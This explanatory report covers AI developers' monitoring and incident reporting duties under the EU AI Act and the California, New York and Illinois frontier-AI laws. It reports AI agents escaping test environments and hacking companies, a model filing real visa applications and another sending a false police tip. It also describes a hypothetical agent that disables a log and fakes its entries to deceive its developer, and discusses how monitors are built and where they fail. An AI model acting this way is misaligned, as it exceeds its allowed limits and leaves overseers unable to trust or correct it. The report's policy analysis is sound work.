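# Post-deployment monitoring and incident reporting duties for AI developers

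## What the duties are and who owes them

AI incident reporting duties legally require companies that build AI systems to tell a public authority when one of those systems fails seriously. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, includes such a duty. It also requires post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting and checking information on how a system behaves once people use it, since a company can report only the failures it notices. California followed in 2025 with a narrower law for the most powerful models. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, but the United States has no general federal duty of this kind. China has a related rule, in force since August 2023, that requires generative AI services to report illegal content to the government.

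### Why governments ask for reports

A developer, the company that builds a model or system, can read the system's logs, rerun a failed task and compare the result with its own earlier tests. Officials and outside researchers usually can't do any of these things. Public databases of AI failures depend on volunteers and press coverage, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) concludes that these databases often lack the information needed to prevent a failure from recurring.

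The gap also makes it hard to write good rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, argues that governments risk entrenching bad policy if they act early and leaving society exposed to serious harm if they wait. California requires the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to disclose evidence about risks, and gives public bodies the means to check it.

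What a report should contain depends on how it will be used. In an emergency, such as a model breaking into other companies' networks, officials need a few facts at once and can wait for the explanation. An Illinois bill, separate from the one the state enacted, justifies reporting by the need for public authorities to learn promptly of dangers that are still unfolding. Reports used to learn from incidents can come more slowly, but engineers and regulators need many of them, including reports of events that ended harmlessly, with enough technical detail to find a cause. Reports used to hold a company accountable must name it and contain facts that would stand up in court.

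These uses conflict in practice. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and found few systems that served both learning and accountability. They give the example of a voluntary scheme in which companies report directly to a regulator. If the regulator can fine companies for what they disclose, they stop reporting, and the chance to learn from those incidents is lost. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need several systems, each with one goal. US aviation already works somewhat like this, as the Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, from pilots to airport employees.

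However, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that voluntary reporting schemes in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It recommends a mandatory channel for certain incidents, a voluntary one for the rest, and a third for members of the public, along with an independent body to investigate the most significant cases.

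The new state laws rely mostly on a single mandatory report for both learning and accountability. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a developer sends the report to the state's emergency management agency and to the Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties. To support learning, the agency must later give legislators a yearly summary without company names. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so any accountability they bring is to officials and not to the public. Mandatory reporting eases the conflict that Wei and Heim describe, because failing to report is itself a violation, but it does not remove that conflict. The developer still judges whether an event meets the legal definition, and a company that worries about the Attorney General has a reason to read that definition narrowly.

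### From event to correction

Suppose an employer in France buys a system that ranks job applicants, and the system starts to mark down people with disabilities. The employer is the deployer, an organisation that uses someone else's AI system in its own work. The firm that built the system is the developer, which EU law calls the "provider". Once the employer rejects people because of the faulty rankings, an incident has occurred, meaning an event in which an AI system causes harm or contributes to it. If a recruiter had caught the fault before rejecting anyone, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, while most of the reportable events in the state laws involve actual death, injury or large-scale damage.

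Somebody then has to detect the problem. The developer may see it in its monitoring data, but the employer's staff or the rejected applicants may well see it sooner, and then the news still has to reach the developer. The next step is classification, which means deciding whether the law requires the developer to report the event. EU law calls such an event a "serious incident", and the three states call it a "critical safety incident". Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the developer must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case before a deadline that depends on severity. It can send an incomplete report first and fill in the rest later.

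The report goes to the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products on sale) in the country where the incident occurred. Its staff must triage it against everything else that has come in. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, as this one does, the authority must inform the national bodies that protect those rights. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the European Commission whether or not it takes any.

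The developer is mainly responsible for the investigation and must assess the risk and correct the fault without delay. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes, because a quick repair could destroy the evidence.

Private companies control every step up to the report. A government can hire more analysts to improve its triage and engineers to improve its investigations, but neither helps with an incident that a deployer never mentioned or a developer classified as minor.

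### Which companies the laws cover

The criteria for which companies are covered differ between EU law and the state laws. Articles 72 (monitoring) and 73 (reporting) of the AI Act apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning systems for listed sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, or AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They apply regardless of the developer's size or the model's power. A small firm with a simple hiring tool is covered, but a general chatbot with millions of users is covered only if its use falls into one of the sensitive areas.

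Article 55 of the same Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which Article 73 leaves out. This is the Act's category for the most capable general models, and the law presumes that it includes any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these models. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out in more detail how to do this, but Article 55 binds developers whether or not they sign it.

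Whether the California, New York and Illinois laws apply depends only on the model and the company behind it. They cover frontier models, which are general models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the EU's threshold is ten times lower. A model between the two thresholds can therefore fall under Article 55 but none of the state laws. Illinois encourages developers of these smaller models to report critical safety incidents voluntarily. It also counts operations from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a model can cross the threshold after its first release.

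Every company that trains a frontier model must report critical safety incidents. "Large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, have further duties under the laws. As the law firm ZwillGen explains, only these large companies must send California their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which means a developer's use of its own model inside the company, including before release. New York and Illinois have the same rule, with summaries normally due every three months.

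Illinois requires developers to report any critical safety incident involving one of their frontier models, whether or not they have released it, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. Article 73 of the EU Act, by contrast, concerns systems that a developer has placed on the EU market. None of the three state laws requires deployers to report incidents.

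| Who is covered | Which authority receives reports | Is the duty in force? |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73:** developers of high-risk AI systems | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred; the AI Office for some systems | On paper since 2 August 2026; in practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| **EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice:** developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since 2 August 2025 |
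| **California SB 53:** developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act:** developers of frontier models | Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| **Illinois SB 315:** developers of frontier models | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | From 1 January 2027 |
| **US federal law:** no general duty on AI developers | None for AI incidents as such | No |

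A large developer active in all these places could soon have to report a single event to five offices: the AI Office, one agency each in California and New York, and two in Illinois.

### When the EU's high-risk duty begins

Article 73, in the first row of the table, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed the main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which determine what counts as high-risk and what developers and deployers of such systems must do. Under the amended EU AI Act's *Article 113*, these sections apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73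 are in a different chapter and do not appear in the postponement.

The duty to report already formally applies, but it covers very little because it binds developers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk have not taken effect. Under the Omnibus, the Act will apply to systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption extends to further units of the same type and model. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Article 26, which requires deployers to tell the developer about a serious incident, is also postponed, so even a developer willing to report would lack one of its main sources of information.

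The timetable for official guidance supports the same conclusion. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance and template for monitoring plans, three months before the first high-risk rules begin. The most plausible reading is that the duty will have practical effect from December 2027. However, legislators could easily have added Articles 72 and 73 to the list of postponed provisions and did not, so a cautious developer of a credit-scoring system, for example, might decide to report a serious failure before then.

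The Omnibus also made two lasting changes to coverage. First, when the same company or corporate group builds both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system on top of it, its serious incident reports will generally go to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. The same applies to high-risk systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Second, the Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent monitoring and reporting requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

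### The three states and the missing federal duty

The state laws closely resemble each other. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them under the common headings of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says they appear to be deliberately coordinated.

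According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers' duties to publish a safety framework and undergo independent audits begin on 1 January 2028. The section on incident reports sets no later date, so reporting begins in 2027. During that year, Illinois law will require large developers to report critical safety incidents but not to publish how they identify and respond to them. This gap matters little because California already requires such a framework.

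The states also differ in how they find out who owes them reports. New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of running the law, and Illinois will publish a list of those that have filed. California has no such filing requirement, as the law firm Davis Polk notes in its comparison with New York. Singer and colleagues say California still has to settle, among other questions, which companies should be subject to SB 53 as it puts the law into practice.

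At the federal level, a developer's reporting duties come from laws written for other purposes. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), lists the main ones. Publicly traded companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors. Some sectors, such as health care and finance, have federal rules on leaks of personal data, and all 50 states have data breach laws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. None of these laws clearly covers a company that discovers alarming behaviour during testing if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed.

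Members of Congress have introduced bills to fill the gap, but the politics are difficult. The federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any new statute would have to survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation.

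All three states allow their officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of the state's own requirements. No such standard existed when Davis Polk analysed the New York law. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits.

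## Watching an AI system after release

The EU requires developers of high-risk systems to look for failures as well as report them. California, New York and Illinois require reports of critical safety incidents but set no minimum standard for monitoring, so each developer largely decides how closely to monitor its systems.

### What each law requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act sets out the fullest monitoring duty. It requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*, the European Commission's online version of the amended text). The developer must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the developer to check that the AI system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk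 AI, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, the developer must also study how it interacts with other AI systems.

The developer must base all this on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. For the hiring tool in the earlier example, the plan might require the firm to collect interview rates from employers every month, compare the rates for applicants with and without a declared disability, and investigate when the gap passes a set size. The article does not list what a plan must contain, and developers will have no official template until the Commission publishes its guidance. A compliance guide, *Post-Market Monitoring (Article 72)*, already treats a monitoring method, data collection mechanisms and a reporting frequency as required contents. Makers of medical devices and some other regulated products can add the AI elements to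 their existing monitoring plans, if this gives equivalent protection. Banks and other financial institutions can do the same for their credit-scoring and insurance systems.

The hiring firm can't get interview rates unless employers supply them. Once the postponed rules apply, Article 26 will require deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions, pass relevant information to the developer, and alert it to serious incidents. But Article 72 exempts the sensitive operational data of police and other law-enforcement deployers, so developers may learn least about some of the uses with the most serious consequences for individuals.

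The *Code of Practice* (2025) describes how developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can monitor for serious incidents. Signatories commit to gathering information about what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. They use this to judge whether its risks are still acceptable and whether to update the model report they file with the AI Office. Between full risk assessments, they also run lighter tests at set points, such as after a certain time or when more users gain access. A signatory that sells products built on its own model must monitor the model inside those products too.

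The Code lists many possible methods, from user feedback forms to searches of public forums for signs of misuse. Signatories must consider the list but don't have to use any particular method on it. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying duties in Article 55 began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

California's main monitoring provision concerns large frontier developers' internal use of their models. It requires them to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule that they communicate in writing. Cal OES quotes the provision on its reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The provision does not require developers to carry out such assessments, or to monitor what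 their own staff and agents do with an unreleased model.

A separate part of the California law partly fills this gap. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess risks from internal use and identify critical safety incidents, though they choose the methods themselves. Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold don't need a framework, so they must report critical safety incidents but don't have to monitor for them under California law.

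### How developers look for problems

Monitoring depends on logs. A chatbot's log typically records each prompt and reply, the time, the account and the model version. For an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, the log also needs to include the commands it ran, the files it opened and the websites it contacted. Without these records, the developer may have only the agent's own account of what it did.

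Popular systems produce too many logs for people to read, so developers use classifiers, which are usually smaller AI models that score how likely a conversation is to involve harms such as weapons or fraud. The developer sets a threshold score above which the software raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more dangerous conversations but also flags more harmless ones. Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations, ideally along with a random sample of those the classifier did not flag. The sample can reveal common problems that the classifier wasn't trained to recognise.

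Developers can also study usage without having staff read individual conversations. In one approach, a model summarizes each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. They might notice a sudden rise in attempts to get around one bank's identity checks. The minimum size protects individual users, but it also hides rare uses, which are likely to include the most dangerous ones.

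Some information has to come from outside the company. A rejected job applicant, for example, knows the result of an automated decision even if the developer's logs don't show it. Wei and Heim write that a reporting system can serve users, victims and anyone else who knows about an incident. The *Code of Practice* suggests anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties (payments to people who find faults). California's portal also accepts confidential reports of critical safety incidents from the public.

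Independent researchers can find faults that ordinary users would miss, but they need access to the model and some protection from the company. Under the *Code of Practice*, signatories give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model and to a version with the fewest safety restrictions. Evaluators can also see any chain of thought, the intermediate text a model produces while working on a problem. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data. A signatory can't normally delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. Signatories don't have to provide this access for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

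The incidents of 2026 suggest that outside sources matter a great deal. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that the public learned of them only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and companies that AI agents had breached. Several places already had reporting laws by then.

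Once someone spots a problem, the right people inside the company have to hear about it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, includes a statement from OpenAI describing its response plans specific to AI safety incidents, its thresholds for escalating problems, and its on-call staff across several departments. The institute found no information on a serious incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind. Arrangements like OpenAI's help only if most alerts that reach on-call staff are worth their time.

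### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion conversations in some period and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It finds 99 dangerous conversations but also flags about a million others, so only about one alert in 10,000 is real. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alert, reviewing them all takes about 33,000 hours, or more than 18 years of full-time work for one person.

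The classifier in this example is very accurate, but it produces many false alerts because what it looks for is rare. Even if it caught every real case, it would produce only one more true alert.

A second filter can greatly reduce the reviewers' work. Suppose the developer runs a slower and more expensive model on only the flagged conversations, and this model keeps 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. Reviewers now have about 10,000 alerts to check, of which 94 are real. This takes about 340 hours, which a small team can finish in a week or two, but the developer now misses six dangerous conversations instead of one.

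| Monitoring set-up | Dangerous conversations caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 99 of 100 | About 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,100 | 33,300 hours |
| With a second filter that keeps 1% of false alerts | 94 of 100 | About 10,000 | 1 in 107 | 340 hours |
| With a second filter that keeps 50% of false alerts | 94 of 100 | About 500,000 | 1 in 5,300 | 16,700 hours |

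The last row shows what happens when both filters make similar mistakes. The harmless conversations that reach the second filter are those the first wrongly flagged, such as a novelist's questions about poison or a chemistry student's homework. If the second filter relies on the same misleading details, it will pass many of the same false alerts. A second filter is more useful when it uses different information, such as the account's history or whether the user went on to ask for practical instructions.

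To estimate what share of dangerous conversations its system catches, the developer has to plant dangerous test conversations and count how many the system flags. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations doesn't work because the missed ones are too rare. After the first classifier has run, one dangerous conversation remains among about 999 million unflagged ones, and someone who reads 10,000 of these at random has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. If the system flags 990 of 1,000 test conversations, the true rate for conversations of that kind is probably within about 0.6 percentage points of 99%. The result is weak evidence of how well the system catches kinds of misuse that the test's designers did not think of.

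Even the 99 true alerts may not be incidents. A log can record that someone asked for help with a weapon and that the model gave it, but not whether the person then built one. A developer that monitors only conversations will learn more about attempted misuse than about harm.

### Watching agents during tests

Monitoring that begins at release comes too late to catch some of the most serious failures. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies have acknowledged that their models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. One case was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the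 summer of 2026. Such a wide range shows that the companies could see little of what happened in their own tests.

In October 2026, the US federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) jointly published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Its ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though some may also apply to deployers. The document uses "super intelligence", the federal government's preferred term for AI.

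The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. It counts even if it affects no one outside the company. If an attacker hijacks an agent with a malicious prompt, the resulting actions count as instructed and fall outside the definition. A control near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Developers who adopt these definitions have to look for broken limits as well as harm. The NSA (2026) notes that control incidents can occur during development, testing or deployment.

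An agent can exceed its limits without writing anything that looks dangerous. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. A classifier that searches for dangerous text would probably not flag a filled-in form. A check on which websites the agent could contact would have been much more likely to stop the submissions.

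NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access a task needs, restricting them where possible to a list of approved network addresses, and sending any other necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. The gateway provides a record that does not depend on the agent's own account of its work. Developers should also limit communication between agents and close off ways for an agent to copy a model or run it unmonitored. They should design all these controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them.

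The agencies call on developers to monitor for unexpected activity and to validate and secure the monitors. Johnson reports that the guidance recommends using outside monitoring tools and searching for hidden places where agents could leave notes for one another. It also warns developers against relying only on AI systems to watch the models they are testing.

That warning conflicts with normal practice. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain models during tests. He attributed this to the volume of data. The chatbot example shows why companies can't just replace AI monitors with people. But they can use fixed technical limits to block actions that no task requires, let AI systems sort the remaining activity, and reserve human reviewers for the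 most suspicious cases and for testing the monitors. Cybersecurity and AI experts interviewed by Johnson's outlet also favour combining these three methods.

Slow detection also delays every later step. Hoefer recounts that another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. Most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew, so a shorter deadline for reporting known incidents would have saved little time. The federal practices cover this earlier stage but are not legally binding.

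### What a developer can't see

Even good monitoring inside a company misses what happens outside its own systems. The largest gap is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. When such a model runs on someone else's machine, its developer receives no logs, can't run a classifier on the conversations and may not know how many people use it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites an experiment at the University of Toronto in which researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. If criminals released such a worm, the model's developer would probably learn of it from the victims or the press.

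The developer of an open-weight model can still search software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse, as the *Code of Practice* suggests. Matias and Zhang propose more broadly that incident reporting cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. Article 72 already does this for some uses. A firm that builds a hiring tool on a downloaded model is the developer of that tool and must monitor it, even though the model's original developer cannot see how the tool is used. Article 72 does not cover the same model in an ordinary chatbot or a private individual's agent.

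A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also miss harm that occurs at the deployer. The hiring firm may see every score its system produces and still not know which applicants have disabilities or whom the employer rejected. With agents, the deployer may not recognise the problem either. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that businesses have trouble establishing a baseline for how their agents behave, which makes the agents harder to secure. If an accounting agent opens 400 invoices overnight, staff can't tell whether it is preparing the quarterly accounts or leaking the invoices unless they know what it usually does.

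Privacy protections also limit monitoring, often for good reason. Some business customers buy access to models on terms that prevent the developer from keeping their prompts. An automated filter can still check each conversation as it happens, but if a victim comes forward months later, the developer has no record to examine. CSET recommends exploring automated collection of technical and contextual data about AI incidents. Anyone building such a system would have to decide how much ordinary users' data to keep in order to investigate a few serious cases.

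The victim of an attack by an AI agent may not know whose model it was. A company under attack might see only an unfamiliar account and the address of a rented server. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to set up channels for affected outsiders to report control incidents, but a victim must first work out which developer to contact. GovAI recommends that governments require more reliable ways of tracing agents. Until they do, no developer will learn of some incidents, and those incidents will go unreported under a law that requires only developers to report.

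### Whether reporting duties reward not looking

A law that requires developers to report only the incidents they find can penalise those that monitor most carefully. Two companies might have equally risky models. One monitors carefully, finds five reportable incidents and pays for the investigations that follow. The other barely monitors, reports nothing and appears safer. As Hoefer observes, a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew could also be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting.

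California's rule on internal use has the same weakness, since a company that carries out fewer assessments has fewer to summarise. The published frameworks limit this weakness because a company must carry out any regular assessments it promises, but the company also decides how much to promise.

The events of 2026 offer some evidence for this concern. Matias and Zhang write that after OpenAI's failed security test became known, model developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. If companies could find these incidents quickly once they looked, they could probably have found at least some of them earlier. This doesn't show that they avoided looking for fear of having to report, since they may not have expected their test environments to fail. Companies also have their own reasons to look, because an undetected fault can harm customers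 or become public through someone else. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government.

The usual remedy is to make monitoring compulsory. Under Article 72, a developer of a high-risk system breaks the law by not monitoring it, even if nothing has gone wrong. An authority can ask for the monitoring plan and compare it with the company's records without having to prove that the company missed an incident. This removes most of the advantage of not looking for incidents.

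A duty to monitor is less effective against a company that monitors half-heartedly than against one that doesn't monitor at all. In the chatbot example, the developer could raise the score that triggers an alert until the classifier caught only 60 of the 100 dangerous conversations and raised far fewer false alarms. It would still have a classifier, a written plan and reviewers, and could say the change saves staff time. The requirement that monitoring be "proportionate" doesn't make clear whether 60 is enough. A stricter standard could set the share of planted test cases that a developer must catch and the time within which staff must review an alert.

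Such figures would be hard to choose. A catch rate that suits weapons-related conversations would make little sense for a hiring tool, where the harm shows up as a statistical difference between groups of applicants. Developers might also tune their classifiers to the official test cases and neglect other dangers. It would be more practical to start by making developers state their own targets in the monitoring plan and publish or file the results. An authority could then question a target that looked too low. The Commission could include this in its template, although guidance does not bind developers as the Act does.

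Governments could also give developers more reason to find problems. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers share their post-deployment risk assessments, incidents and near misses with government, independent experts and one another. Only developers that contributed would receive the safety information that others shared, so a company that monitored well and reported what it found would get early warnings about faults that its own models might have. This depends on developers sharing information that their competitors can use, and a company that expected to learn little from the others would have no more reason to look for problems than before.

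## Which events must be reported

Once reviewers confirm that an alert is real, the developer has to decide whether the law requires a report, which depends mostly on the harm caused. Under the EU AI Act, a single death or serious injury can be enough. California, New York and Illinois share a definition with four categories, three of which apply only after a death, an injury or a disaster. These laws often don't cover a dangerous failure that hurt nobody, and California legislators now want to change that.

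### The EU's "serious incident"

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out, these are:

- someone's death, or serious damage to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is serious and can't be reversed
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
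- serious harm to property or the environment.

An infrastructure failure has to be both serious and irreversible to qualify. If a faulty system blacks out a city for six hours and engineers then restore the power, the blackout alone probably doesn't qualify. A hospital patient's death during the blackout would qualify, because the system indirectly led to it.

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on these terms by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, and Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed it as a draft in August 2026. In it, the European Commission (2025) interprets "incident or malfunctioning" broadly, with examples that include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. Harm from misuse can also count as a serious incident if the developer could reasonably have foreseen the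 misuse, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). For example, an employer might automatically reject every low-scoring applicant even though the instructions tell recruiters to read each application.

Developers must also report harm that a system causes indirectly, even if a person such as a doctor or bank employee makes the final decision. The draft's examples of indirect harm include a wrong medical analysis and a loan refusal, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025).

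Under the draft, a malfunction counts as a cause of harm if the harm would probably not have happened without it. This test is harder to apply when a fault only makes an existing kind of mistake more common. Suppose dispatchers working alone gave too low a priority to 5 of every 100 heart attack calls, and they do so for 8 when using a faulty version of a system that ranks calls by urgency. The fault causes three extra delays per 100 calls. But if one of the eight delayed patients suffers lasting heart damage, the chance that the fault caused that patient's delay is only about 38%.

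If "probably" means more than 50%, none of these injuries counts as a serious incident, although the fault clearly injures people. Article 73 requires a report once a causal link is reasonably likely, and 38% could well meet that standard. The draft mentions both standards in the same sentence, and the final version should specify which one applies. The Act is clearer about deaths, which a developer must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause.

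The Act requires the other harms, apart from death, to be serious, but it sets no such condition for infringements of fundamental rights. Under a literal reading, unlawfully rejecting a single job applicant would be a serious incident. The draft guidance counts only significant, large-scale infringements, a limit that the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains as a way to prevent too many reports. The guidance will not bind the courts, however, so a judge could follow the literal text.

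Developers will also have to judge what "large-scale" means. Suppose 3,000 people with disabilities apply for jobs through the hiring tool from the earlier example, and a fault cuts their interview rate from 10% to 8%, so 60 people lose an interview. If the applicants were spread across several hundred employers, only the developer could see the pattern.

Under Article 73, makers of AI medical devices have to report only infringements of rights. The same applies to developers of systems for the listed sensitive uses if they already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. If an AI medical device contributes to a patient's death, its maker reports the death under the medical device rules. The company avoids reporting the same death twice, but an AI regulator looking for similar faults in different industries may not see the report.

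### What changes for general-purpose models

Article 3(49) refers to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to the general-purpose models inside them. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) points out that the draft guidance leaves out the separate duty for these models, so the guidance doesn't resolve the difference.

The Code of Practice fills much of this gap. Signatories report when they find, or have good reason to suspect, that their model helped cause one of the harms in Article 3(49). The Code states that harm to health includes mental health, which matters for chatbots. Signatories also report serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, even if nobody is hurt. These include cyberattacks and the copying of the model's weights (the trained parameters) out of the company, whether by a thief or by the model itself.

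This addition makes the Code's definition broader than the Act's. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that a theft of model weights is not a serious incident under Article 55 until it leads to harm.

### The four categories in the state laws

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has four categories:

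- **Weights:** someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under further conditions.

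Under the weights category, a developer might discover within hours that someone has copied its best model and still have no duty to report the theft to the state. The duty would begin if the thief used the model a year later in an attack that injured people, but by then the developer may be unable to tell that the attacker used its model.

The loss-of-control category requires only one injury. If an agent ignores a command to stop and breaks a factory worker's arm, the developer probably has to report it. The developer doesn't have to report the same agent for deleting a company's records if nobody is hurt. The law does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear how far an agent must depart from its instructions to qualify. An agent that takes one forbidden step and then stops when told to might not.

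The catastrophe category depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
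- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form and lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

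These conditions leave out some very large harms. A cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage counts if a model runs it alone, but probably not if a criminal directs the model step by step, because a human is then supervising the attack. Sixty deaths in sixty unrelated conversations also don't qualify, because they did not arise from a single incident.

It is also uncertain when a catastrophic risk has "materialised". Suppose a terrorist uses a model's advice to release a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but doctors contain the outbreak after ten deaths. Arnold and Llerena treat the figures for deaths and damage as a minimum for actual harm, so the developer would have nothing to report. A developer could also read the law as covering any event that caused some harm and could have caused a catastrophe. The first reading fits the word "materialised" better, but the second makes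 more sense for a law meant to warn officials of danger.

### When a model deceives its developer

The deception category is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, but it has several conditions. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up some training software. The agent switches off a log that slows the software down, then writes false entries so that the log still appears to be running.

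The agent must have used "deceptive techniques". The false entries probably are deceptive, though switching off the log openly would not be. Arnold and Llerena warn that deception is hard to define if it depends on an AI system's intentions, since an agent may simply be using every available means to finish its task.

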